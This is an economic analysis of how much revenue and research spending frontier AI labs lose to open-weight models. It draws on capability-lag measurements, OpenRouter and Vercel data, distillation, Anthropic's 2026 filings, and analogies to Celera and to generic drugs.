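Scientists use open models heavily, but estimates of how much vary because studies count different things. Trišović and colleagues examined more than half a million papers and found that 78% of the models scientists had adopted since 2019 were open. Scientists customized open models in 40% of cases and closed models in 18%. Most of these were image models, however, and use of closed models grew by 423% a year from 2020 to 2023, compared with 24% for open ones.

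In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and found that open-weight models accounted for 44% of the 2026 papers that used only one family of language models. GPT's share of such papers fell from 81% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote about a quarter of the 2026 papers but accounted for 44% of the growth in open-weight use since 2023, and they mostly chose Chinese models such as Qwen. The share of papers using Llama fell over the last year. Given these patterns, Dunivin doubts that scientists are turning to open models out of a commitment to open science.

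These shares measure which models researchers picked, not how much research would have been lost without open ones. Many of the scientists now using Qwen would presumably have used GPT instead. Their papers might have been just as good when published, but other scientists would have had more trouble checking them later.

Dong and colleagues found that, of the 20,575 language-research papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 72% relied on at least one version that the developer had since marked for retirement, and 34% on at least one already shut down. For 1,348 papers, all of these closed models had been shut down, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service. Anyone who kept a copy of an open model's weights can still run it. The value of this benefit is hard to estimate because most papers are never rerun and a few matter a great deal.

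### What happened when a company charged for genes

The best evidence that open access leads to more innovation comes from genetics. Around 2000, the public Human Genome Project and a private company, Celera, were both sequencing human DNA. The public project released its data at once. Celera published a draft in 2001 but charged drug companies $5 million to $15 million a year for access to its data, and required anyone developing a commercial product from it to negotiate a license. Academics could use the data freely for non-commercial research. By 2003 the public project had sequenced all the genes in Celera's data, which ended the restrictions.

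In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2010) compared the 1,682 genes that Celera had controlled with other genes. By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 publications each, while other genes sequenced in the same year had 2.1. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

Part of this difference existed from the start, because the public project had started with genes of known medical importance. Williams therefore also tracked individual genes before and after the restrictions ended, and compared Celera genes released in 2002 with those released in 2003. Earlier publications about a gene did not predict which year it became public, so the two groups were probably about equally promising. Years later, scientists still knew less about the genes released in 2003. Williams estimates that Celera's control reduced later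 research and product development by 20 to 30%, even though it lasted two years at most.

An analyst should not apply that percentage directly to closed models. Williams attributes the loss to the difficulty of negotiating licenses, but a company building an application on a closed model can usually sign up and pay a published price. For this kind of work, closed models probably hold back innovation less than Celera did. They could hold it back more for work that needs the weights, such as studying a model's internals, because the developer may not offer the weights at any price.

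Williams also takes Celera's entry into the race as given. Many observers credit Celera with pushing the public project to speed up, and it may have entered only because it expected to charge for its data. If so, Celera may have saved the whole field time, even though its restrictions then slowed work on 6% of the genes. Frontier labs make a similar argument about closed models. Williams suggests that a lump-sum payment to Celera might have been better for society than letting it restrict access, because the payment would still have rewarded the company while letting researchers use the genes at once.

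## Estimate the revenue that frontier labs lose

Like Celera, a frontier lab can charge a premium only until a competitor offers an equivalent product. If the first equivalent is an open-weight model, the premium lasts as long as the capability lag. The lab's loss depends on the length of that lag, how far the lab's profit falls when it ends, and how many of the open model's customers would otherwise have paid the lab.

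### Measuring the lag

For each open model, Raschka counts the days from when the public could first use a closed model that scored at least as high to when the open model's developer published its weights. This gives 64 days between Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. No open model had beaten Kimi's score by December 3, so someone using only open models was then 93 days behind the frontier. An analyst estimating what Anthropic earned from Fable 5.1 needs the 64-day figure, because the premium period ended when Kimi's weights were published.

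The lag varies a lot between releases. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on December 1, 2026.

Epoch AI instead calculated an average lag. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. This standard is lenient, since an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5% of random resamplings of the test scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag in the same data was six months.

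Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, using data from METR, a group that measures the length of task a model can complete half the time. Closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones.

| Measure | Date or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release (Raschka) | November 4, 2026 | 64 days |
| General index, best open model (Raschka) | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
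| General index, best American open model (Raschka) | December 3, 2026 | 177 days |
| General index, average (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Cybersecurity is one of the areas where open models are further behind, though the lag has shrunk. In its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

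Whether the lag seems to be shrinking can also depend on the test. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) drew a straight line through the lags on one popular index and found that it reached zero on December 3. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not take the forecast seriously. Across 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed just under five months for two years. It had fallen from 15 months to one or two on coding but had grown moderately on most other tests. When December 3 came, Raschka's figure for the lag, from a related index by the same testing firm, was still 93 days.

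In Mozilla's data, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. The previous straight-line forecast did not hold, so this one is too unreliable to plan around.

How far open models lag in coding matters more for revenue than their average lag, because coding accounts for so much of what developers buy. If Dborin is right that open models are only a month or two behind on coding tests, labs have less time to charge a premium where they earn the most. Yet Anthropic still received more than four-fifths of coding spending on Vercel in July 2026, so either the tests don't measure something that programmers pay for or customers are slow to switch.

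### Old benchmarks and unreleased models

Any single index can also go out of date. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that every benchmark is useful only for the models of its era. People design a benchmark to separate the models of the day, and developers then work on it until every good model scores near the top and it no longer separates them. In 2023, for instance, the standard tests included school-level word problems and programming tasks confined to a single function, which don't measure how well agents perform when they work for hours.

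Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each, a frontier lab turns promising research into a much better model. Other developers then work out what it did and close the gap. Because the lag widens and narrows in each era, an average over several years combines times when the leader was far ahead with times when others had almost caught up. Using separate tests for each era, Cloutier and colleagues found that open models matched the era's first closed model in half the time it had taken in the previous era.

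If the lag does move in cycles, a lab earns most of its premium just after it introduces a new kind of ability, and today's lag of 64 or 93 days would be a poor guide to the lag after the next new ability. The halving of the lag is weaker evidence, since it comes from three eras and from benchmarks that the analysts chose partly by taste. It also measures how long open models take to match the first closed model of each era, and by then the lab may be selling its third or fourth.

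All these measurements start when the public gets access to a closed model, but labs often finish it earlier. Epoch AI notes that labs sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the true gap in ability is probably longer than the measured one. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot practice on, which also makes the measured gap too small.

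An analyst should be careful about adding this hidden time to the premium period. Suppose a lab finishes a model in January, releases it in April, and an open model matches it in June. The true lag is five months, but the lab could charge a premium for only two of them. It also lost sales during the three months before release, but the open model didn't cause that loss. The hidden lead does give the lab a better model to release when an open one catches up.

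### What a shorter lag costs

Suppose a model earns its lab $500 million of gross profit a month until an open model matches it, then $200 million a month, and the lab replaces it after 12 months. If L is the lag in months, total gross profit in millions of dollars is

500 × L + 200 × (12 − L) = 2,400 + 300 × L.

Each extra month of lag is therefore worth $300 million. The table shows what would be left after subtracting each of three possible development costs.

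| Lag | Gross profit | If development cost $2.5 billion | If it cost $3.3 billion | If it cost $4.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | $5.1 billion | +$2.6 billion | +$1.8 billion | +$0.6 billion |
| 4 months | $3.6 billion | +$1.1 billion | +$0.3 billion | −$0.9 billion |
| 2 months | $3.0 billion | +$0.5 billion | −$0.3 billion | −$1.5 billion |

The cheapest model recovers its cost in every case. The $3.3 billion model does so only if the lag is at least three months, and the $4.5 billion model only if it is at least seven, so a shorter lag rules out the most expensive projects first. Gross profit is about $1.3 billion higher with the six to seven months measured for cybersecurity than with the 64 days measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is enough to decide whether the $3.3 billion project goes ahead.

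The assumption that profit falls to $200 million matters at least as much as the lag. If most customers stay and profit falls only to $400 million, a model with a two-month lag earns $5.0 billion, nearly as much as one with a nine-month lag and a fall to $200 million. There is some evidence that customers do stay. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept strong demand on OpenRouter at $3 per million input tokens. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 73% on a coding test, compared with 60% for Claude without extended reasoning. But Gemini was a closed model, and it was only a few weeks old, so this shows loyalty over weeks rather than months.

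The loss also depends on what would have ended the premium if the open model had never appeared. With no competitor for 12 months, the lab in the example would earn $6.0 billion, and an open model arriving after four months would cost it $2.4 billion. But if a closed rival would have matched the lab's model after five months anyway, with the same effect on profit, the lab would have earned $3.9 billion without the open model, which therefore costs it only $300 million. The open model's lag is four months in both cases, so an analyst can't estimate the loss from the lag without knowing how soon a closed rival would have caught up.

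### Sales taken from labs and sales that are new

Closed labs lose revenue only from open-model customers who would otherwise have paid them. Other customers would have bought nothing, and token counts cannot separate the two groups. Shrivastava (2026) reports in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* that the five models processing the most tokens on OpenRouter in June 2026 were all open. But Google alone handled 28.7% of the requests, and Anthropic and OpenAI together handled about another 20%.

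Fradkin studied three model releases on OpenRouter in early 2025 to see where a new model's customers come from. If a new model takes sales from an existing one, use of the older model should fall as the new one spreads. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly fell, while use of DeepSeek's models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B showed no obvious change. Google released the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash the same month, and it was soon used more than any comparable model, but Fradkin saw no drop in use of the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro also seemed to expand the market, although Google was offering it free with usage limits.

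Fradkin also found that popular applications used several models at once. Two coding tools, Cline and Roo Code, relied most on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but also sent a good deal of work to Gemini and DeepSeek. A company that adds an open model may therefore keep its closed one for other tasks.

All three of the new models were closed, so the study doesn't measure sales lost to open ones. Its method can also miss losses, because traffic on OpenRouter grew about fivefold in those three months, and in a market growing that fast a model can lose many customers to a rival without its total use falling. Some of the apparent growth may have come from people who already bought from Google directly and moved to OpenRouter to try the new model.

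*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) directly examined switching between open and closed models over 27 weeks, from August 2025 to February 2026. Developers rarely change a model's price, so individual models provide almost no evidence of how customers respond to price. Lisk grouped 53 models into 20 products, such as one company's flagship models or its cheap ones. A group's average price changes more, partly because customers shift between the models inside it.

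Lisk then estimated how much use of one product changes when the price of another changes by 1%. The average was 0.126% if both products were open or both were closed, and 0.008% if one was open and the other closed. Switching was therefore about 15 times stronger within each group than between them. Taken literally, these estimates imply that a 90% price cut on one open product would reduce use of a typical closed product by only about 2%.

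The estimate is fragile, though it would be very reassuring for the frontier labs if it were right. Lisk had to assume the size of the total market, and set it at twice OpenRouter's volume. Assuming one and a half times hardly changed the result, but at two and a half times the ratio jumped to 52, and at three times the model broke down. Nagle and Yue estimated that the real market was roughly a hundred times OpenRouter's volume or more. Lisk also measured responses to price, whereas the labs worry mainly about open models becoming good enough to replace theirs. The data ends in February 2026, months before Kimi K3 and the rapid growth in open-model use that summer.

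Vercel's figures for July 2026, when open-weight models received 8.6% of spending, allow a rough estimate of the direct loss. If users of open models had instead bought the same volume from cheap closed models and paid 25 to 85% more, as in Nagle and Yue's reverse exercise, closed developers would have earned about 12 to 17% more on Vercel than they did. If half of that use would not have existed without open models, the loss falls to between 6 and 9%.

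Much of this money would have gone to the labs with the cheapest closed models, so a lab that mainly sells expensive ones would have lost less. But the estimate leaves out the revenue that labs lost by cutting prices to keep customers. Open models gained share on Vercel in August, so the loss has probably grown since.

### Distillation

Developers of open models can also catch up faster through distillation, which means training on a closed model's answers to many questions and tasks. These answers give them worked examples of good reasoning or code that would otherwise have taken months of experiments and a lot of paid human labor to produce. Cloutier and colleagues count distillation among the reasons that no lab's advance stays secret for long.

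Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of training cheaper models on Claude's answers through "industrial-scale distillation campaigns", according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Critics reply that distillation is a standard part of AI development, and that Anthropic is in a weak position to complain because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books.

The reply about copyright doesn't affect how much revenue labs lose to distillation, though it may be a fair comment on Anthropic. The first reply is more relevant, but it covers two different practices. Labs routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones, which takes nothing from anyone else. Training on a competitor's answers shortens that competitor's lead, however common the practice is. The best sign that this matters is the delay to Z.ai's flagship model, which unnamed sources blamed partly on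 better blocking of distillation. No one has publicly measured how many weeks or months distillation takes off the lag.

Distillation and open weights are separate causes of lost revenue, though people often discuss them together because the same Chinese companies are accused of distilling rivals' models and also publish their own weights. A company can distill a rival's model and keep the result closed, or publish weights that it developed without copying anyone. To separate the two effects, suppose a follower needs six months to match the lab's model on its own and four months with distillation. As before, the lab earns $500 million a month until the follower catches up. After that, it earns $200 million a month if the follower publishes its weights and $350 million if the follower keeps them closed, because a closed rival has more reason to keep its own price up.

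| Lab's gross profit over 12 months | Follower keeps its model closed | Follower publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation, match after 6 months | $5.1 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Distillation, match after 4 months | $4.8 billion | $3.6 billion |

With these made-up numbers, distillation alone costs the lab $0.3 billion and publication alone costs $0.9 billion. Together they cost $1.5 billion, more than the sum of the two, because distillation makes the lab face the cheaper competitor sooner. Blocking distillation would recover $0.6 billion even if every open-weight model stayed legal. An analyst who blames the whole $1.5 billion on open weights will therefore overestimate how much a ban on them would recover.

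Anthropic's position separates the two similarly. Axios reports that it was the only frontier lab that declined to sign an open letter against restricting open-weight models. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban, and described less capable open models as "a public good". OpenAI and Google signed, even though they also depend on selling closed models. They may expect to lose little, but signing a popular letter was also good politics.

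### Anthropic's revenue in 2026

Anthropic is the frontier lab with the most detailed public accounts, because it filed to sell shares in October 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarter-over-quarter growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. These rates imply revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, which agrees with the first-half total of $16.3 billion in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

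A company whose revenue grew twelvefold in a year has clearly not lost its market to free models, but its revenue might have grown even faster without them. The slowdown looks like evidence of such a loss, and its timing fits Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July. Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth, and reported that the host Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. At OpenRouter's average price in late November, that volume would bring in only about $0.5 billion a quarter, though some Fireworks customers might have paid Anthropic several times as much for the same work.

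There are at least six other explanations:

- Growth of 144% a quarter had to end soon. Another year of it would have taken Anthropic's revenue to about $410 billion a quarter. This can't be the whole explanation, because growth also slowed in dollars, from about $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.
- Closed rivals were competing harder, with that summer's price cuts and cheaper models.
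- Anthropic cut some of its own prices, which reduces revenue at first even if no customer leaves. Open models may have caused part of those cuts.
- Anthropic may not have had enough computing to serve everyone who wanted to buy. It mainly blamed its third-quarter operating loss on expensive short-term computing contracts, and a company with falling demand would hardly need those.
- A few customers matter a great deal. Nolan reports that the top five provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, so one of them could noticeably change a quarter's growth by moving some work elsewhere. Nearly half of revenue also came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing models.
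- Some revenue came from customers Anthropic did not want. It estimated that 5 to 7% of the year's revenue was from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. At the third quarter's level, cutting them all off would cost roughly $0.9 to $1.2 billion a quarter.

The loss of access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 does not easily explain the slowdown. A US export-control order took both models offline for about 20 days, in June according to Shrivastava. A June outage would have reduced second-quarter revenue, making third-quarter growth look faster. It could explain the slowdown only if it continued into July, or if customers who switched to other models did not come back. Some of them may well have chosen open models.

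Profit margins don't show how much revenue labs lose to open models either. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and some donations, rose from −13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second, according to Nolan. Open models were improving throughout, so they were evidently not forcing Anthropic to sell at cost, but the strongest open releases came later.

The estimate of Anthropic's lost revenue therefore depends on the growth an analyst would have expected without open models. If revenue had risen by $6.8 billion again in the third quarter, it would have reached $18.4 billion, about $1.4 billion more than it did. Open models could account for none, some or all of that difference, which is about 8% of the quarter's revenue. An analyst who instead assumes that growth would have stayed at 144% gets a shortfall of $11 billion, almost all of it due to that assumption.

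## Estimate how much research is lost when revenue falls

A lab that loses a dollar of gross profit to open-weight models may cut its research by a dollar, by a few cents or not at all. The R&D pass-through is the fall in a lab's research spending for each dollar of gross profit it loses. With it, an analyst can turn a loss of sales into a loss of research:

research lost by the lab = pass-through × gross profit lost.

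Gross profit is revenue minus the cost of serving customers. If a customer who pays $100 a month leaves and the lab saves $40 in computing costs, the lab loses $60 of gross profit. If the lab instead keeps the customer by cutting the price by $30, its computing costs stay the same and it loses the full $30. With a pass-through of 0.5, research spending falls by $30 a month in the first case and $15 in the second.

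### What sets the pass-through

A lab without outside money must fund research from its revenue. If its gross profit falls by $1 billion, it has to cut $1 billion from research or something else, however promising the research is, so its pass-through can be close to one. A lab that can borrow or sell shares can decide whether to build a new model based on whether the model will earn more than it costs. Current revenue still gives the lab cash, but it matters mainly as a sign of what future models will earn.

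Suppose a well-funded lab is considering five projects that cost $2 billion each. It expects them to bring in gross profits of $6 billion, $4 billion, $3 billion, $2.3 billion and $2.2 billion, so it plans to do all five. Competition from open-weight models then lowers the expected gross profit on every project by the same percentage.

| Fall in expected profit | Gross profit lost on the five projects | Projects the lab drops | Research lost | Pass-through |
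|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.88 billion | None | $0 | 0 |
| 10% | $1.75 billion | One | $2 billion | 1.14 |
| 30% | $5.25 billion | Two | $4 billion | 0.76 |

A 5% fall doesn't reduce research, because even the weakest project still earns more than it costs. A 10% fall lowers that project's profit to $1.98 billion, just below its cost, so the lab cuts $2 billion of research in response to a $1.75 billion fall in profit. The amount of research lost per dollar of lost profit depends on how many projects were close to breaking even, which outsiders cannot see. For the same reason, economists have not been able to measure how research responds to longer patents.

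An AI company's valuation can fall considerably before its research suffers. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Sacra, so the new investors received about 6.7% of the company. At a valuation 20% lower, the same money would have bought 8.4%. The existing shareholders would have been poorer, but the research budget could have stayed the same. If confidence collapsed, however, investors might refuse to provide that much money on any terms.

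How much research is lost also depends on who controls the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. Shareholders who wanted less research and more profit could not easily outvote them.

### Anthropic's spending, cash and commitments

Anthropic's October 2026 filing and its November amendment list costs by type, such as computing and staff, so an analyst cannot tell from them how much the company spends on research. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, $3.15 billion on personnel, and $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships, against revenue of $16.3 billion. In the third quarter, computing cost $9.86 billion, more than in the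 entire first half. Sacra warns that this expense covers more than serving customers, so subtracting it from revenue does not give the gross profit.

Anthropic's entire computing bill in the third quarter was 58% of revenue, so it had at least $7.1 billion left after paying for the computing used to serve customers. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's inference computing cost about two-thirds of revenue in late 2025. Anthropic's share must have been lower, because at that rate it would have spent $11.3 billion serving customers, more than its whole computing bill. If half the computing went to research, Anthropic was spending about $4.9 billion a quarter on research computing.

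Anthropic's payments to its sales partners are also uncertain. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the filing omits what Anthropic pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and what it earns through each company's cloud marketplace.

Cash did not limit Anthropic's research in 2026, so the company had no need to cancel experiments after one weak quarter. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including an unused credit line (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Its operations also brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of the year.

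Computing was scarcer than money. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing, which cost significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts. Franzen adds that cloud providers have at times been unwilling to supply as much as Anthropic wanted. When machines are scarce, a lab has to divide them between serving customers and running experiments. If a customer moves to an open model, the lab can rent fewer machines or give the freed ones to its researchers, so losing customers could increase research in the short run.

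Anthropic's financial position is less comfortable over several years. It has signed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. By Sacra's figures, about $447.5 billion is due before 2031, which averages roughly $116 billion a year after those first twelve months. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) estimates that about $213.8 billion, or 24% of the total, is conditional or can be terminated.

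Most customers have made no such promises to Anthropic, because sales billed by use provided 80% of first-half revenue. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) expected the share offering to raise another $100 billion, which would cover less than a year of the later payments. If open models slowed Anthropic's growth for several years, it would have to raise more money or cut the costs it still controlled, including researchers' pay and new experiments. It would also have unused computing capacity, which it could turn over to research. The commitments therefore make a long fall in revenue more dangerous for the company, but its research computing would not fall by the same amount.

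OpenAI has relied much more on investors. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, from accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar it earned, so its gross profit that year cannot have determined the size of its research budget. But a lab with such large losses is more exposed to a change in investors' expectations than one that roughly breaks even.

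Some investors have reason to keep funding a lab when its revenue falls, because they also sell to it. Google owns part of Anthropic and is one of its largest computing suppliers, with a contract worth at least $121.3 billion. Some of the money investors put into Anthropic returns to Google as sales, so Google may support research that an ordinary investor would consider too risky.

### Smaller rewards and a stronger need to stay ahead

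Competition weakens a company's incentive to do research by reducing what it earns from a success, but also strengthens that incentive by increasing what it loses by not innovating. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combines both effects in a model of two firms that are either level or one step apart in technology.

Suppose a firm that is one step ahead earns $10 million a year and the firm behind it earns nothing. If the two are level, each earns $4 million when competition is weak and $1 million when it is strong.

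| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of each firm when level | $4 million | $1 million |
| Gain from moving ahead of a level rival | $6 million | $9 million |
| Gain from catching up with a leader | $4 million | $1 million |

Stronger competition gives evenly matched firms more reason to pull ahead, but gives a follower less reason to catch up. When competition is weak, firms are evenly matched most of the time, so strengthening it increases research overall. When competition is already strong, one firm soon pulls ahead and the industry spends most of its time with a leader and a discouraged follower, so more competition reduces research. As competition increases, research therefore rises and then falls, in an inverted U.

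Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data on British companies from 1973 to 1994, using patents weighted by how often later patents cited them. The curve was steeper in industries where firms were technologically close. But Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close enough to resemble the level firms. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own research. He also attributes its weaker third quarter partly to how good its models were relative to competitors'. If these labs cut research to save money, they would risk their remaining sales.

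A closed developer whose best model only equals a free one is closer to the follower in the example. Catching up would give it a product that hosts already sell for little more than it costs to run. This may be one reason the number of closed developers on OpenRouter hardly changed in 2025. The damage to research may therefore be greater at companies that never reach the frontier than at the labs that complain about open models.

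### How the incentive changes when the lead is short

In the example above, competition doesn't affect the leader's $10 million. In practice, the sooner an open-weight model catches up, the less time the leader has to earn that money, so the loss also depends on the lag.

A hypothetical lab is deciding whether to replace its current model for the next 12 months. Without open competition, the current model would earn $350 million of gross profit a month and a new one would earn $500 million. With open competition, an open model has already matched the current one, which earns $100 million a month. A new model would still earn $500 million a month until an open model matched it, and $200 million a month after that.

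| | New model | Current model | Gain from the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open competitor | $6.0 billion | $4.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Open model matches after 4 months | $3.6 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Open model matches after 2 months | $3.0 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Open model matches after 1 month | $2.7 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion |

If the new model costs $2 billion to develop, the lab builds it only when it expects a four-month lead. Without an open competitor, the lab would rather keep selling its current model, because a new one would mostly replace profits it already earns, a point Arrow made about monopolists in 1962. With a lead of two months or less, the new model would not earn back its cost.

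These numbers are made up, but they show that open models can increase the incentive to do research at one lag and reduce it at another. The measured lags range from 64 days to six or seven months, so open models could easily increase the incentive at some of them and reduce it at others. The lab's total profit is also lower in every row with an open competitor, so a lab that had to finance the new model from current sales might have less money to build it even when it had more reason to.

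### What generic drugs did to early research

The pharmaceutical industry has a similar cost structure, and economists have better data on it. A new drug is expensive to develop, but once its legal protection ends, other companies can sell cheap generic versions. Generics' share of US prescriptions rose from 43% in 1996 to 72% in 2008. *Generic Competition and the Incentives for Early-Stage Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Branstetter, Chatterjee and Higgins, 2014) studies how branded-drug companies changed their research in response.

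The study followed each company in each therapeutic market, such as diuretics or beta blockers, from 1998 to 2010. It measured research by counting the new compounds that a company first put into laboratory testing or the earliest human trials. It measured generic competition by taking the previous year's volume of generic sales in that market as a share of those sales plus the company's own branded sales. The comparison adjusted for lasting differences between companies and markets, industry-wide changes from year to year, and influences such as prices and scientific opportunity.

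A 10% increase in generic competition lowered the number of early-stage compounds in the same market by 6 to 7%. A company that would have started 30 compounds in that market would start about two fewer. An earlier version of the study, *Starving (or Fattening) the Golden Goose*, estimated a decline of about 8%, and of about 6% for novel compounds.

A company whose research is failing could produce the same pattern. If it launches few new drugs while its old ones lose protection, the poor research raises the generic share, rather than the other way round. Branstetter and colleagues tried several methods to rule this out. They also note that many generics arrived early because their makers successfully challenged patents in court. These challenges accounted for more than 40% of generic entry by the end of the 2000s, and the branded companies did not choose their timing.

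The total number of new compounds in early development rose over the period, even as companies moved away from markets full of generics. The decline in those markets came disproportionately from companies' less productive programs. Within markets, companies also shifted toward biologics, large-molecule drugs for which generic makers then had no practical legal way to enter the US market. Branstetter and colleagues do not conclude that society lost anything, since companies may have turned to diseases for which patients had fewer good treatments.

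The 6 to 7% is therefore not a pass-through. It relates compounds to generic sales rather than research spending to lost profit. It also describes research that left one market, much of which may have moved to another. A study of only the markets with many generics would have found a loss that did not occur across the industry as a whole.

A drug company can move its research from blood pressure drugs to cancer drugs, but a frontier lab has fewer alternatives because its main model competes in almost every market at once. Labs can still favor work that open models are slow to match, such as cybersecurity, or build products around the model, as Anthropic has done with its programming agent Claude Code. Such a shift could reduce general research without reducing total research spending, so a pass-through measured in dollars would miss it.

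Timing also differs, because a drug company usually knows years ahead roughly when its protection will end, whereas an AI lab has to guess how many weeks or months it has. The drug study left out companies with no approved product, which are most like AI startups that have yet to sell anything. The study is good evidence that companies redirect research away from cheap competition, but much weaker evidence of how far total AI research would fall.

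### Who pays for open models, and why

Developers of open models do research too, and some of it would not exist without open releases. An analyst should subtract that part from what the labs lose:

net research lost = pass-through × gross profit lost − research that open releases make possible.

A company can profit from giving a model away if doing so leads people to buy something else it sells. Nvidia sells chips, and anyone who runs a free model needs hardware. If a chip maker keeps 50 cents of profit from each dollar of sales, a $500 million open model pays for itself once it leads customers to spend an extra $1 billion on the company's chips. Meta explained its early releases by saying that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Alibaba sells cloud services to companies that use its Qwen models.

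Chinese labs also gain customers they could not reach with a closed model. A company that refuses to send its data to China can still use Moonshot's Kimi K3 through an American host. If the company gets used to Moonshot's models, Moonshot has a better chance of selling it something later.

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, a University of Florida study, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to measure whether openness pays. They collected data on 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025, including how many developers on Hugging Face built on each model every month. They also scored each model's openness on six criteria, such as its license and how much the developer revealed about its training data.

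They assumed that companies choose the most profitable level of openness, where the cost of being slightly more open equals the short-run gain plus the long-run gain. They estimated that the short-run gain covered less than half the cost, and concluded that companies were opening their models mainly for long-run benefits. Only Alibaba's Qwen models showed a clear short-run gain.

In their account, the long-run gain comes from learning. Outside developers find faults, publish training data and work out better ways to adapt a model, and its owner uses what they learn in the next version. Each additional 100 developers was associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models in this part of the study had an average of 24 developers, which implies a rise of only about 0.01. The estimate relies on 62 pairs of successive models, and the rise may instead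 have come from owners of popular models investing more in the next one.

The size of the long-run return is also uncertain for other reasons. Jamison and Yu inferred it from companies' choices rather than from later profits, so their estimate would count government support or a wish to hurt a rival as long-run value. To estimate the cost of openness, they first assumed a short-run value of 2.5 for each developer who adopts a model, but they ended up estimating that value at 0.03, about 80 times lower. When they tried feeding the new value back into the calculation until the two agreed, the results were unstable.

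The study compares more and less open releases among models with published weights, so it cannot show what a company gains by publishing weights or what closed labs lose. Jamison and Yu estimate that greater openness attracted more developers to weak models, but that this effect shrank as model quality rose and disappeared at a quality score of about 0.43. The best model in the data scored 0.575. Open developers that approach the frontier may therefore have less reason to stay open, which would limit both the harm to closed labs and the research that open releases pay for.

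### What closed labs get back

Closed labs can use what open developers publish. In 2024, for example, DeepSeek described group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Earlier methods commonly trained a second model to judge whether each answer was better or worse than expected. DeepSeek's method instead compares several answers to the same problem, which saves the computing a second model would need.

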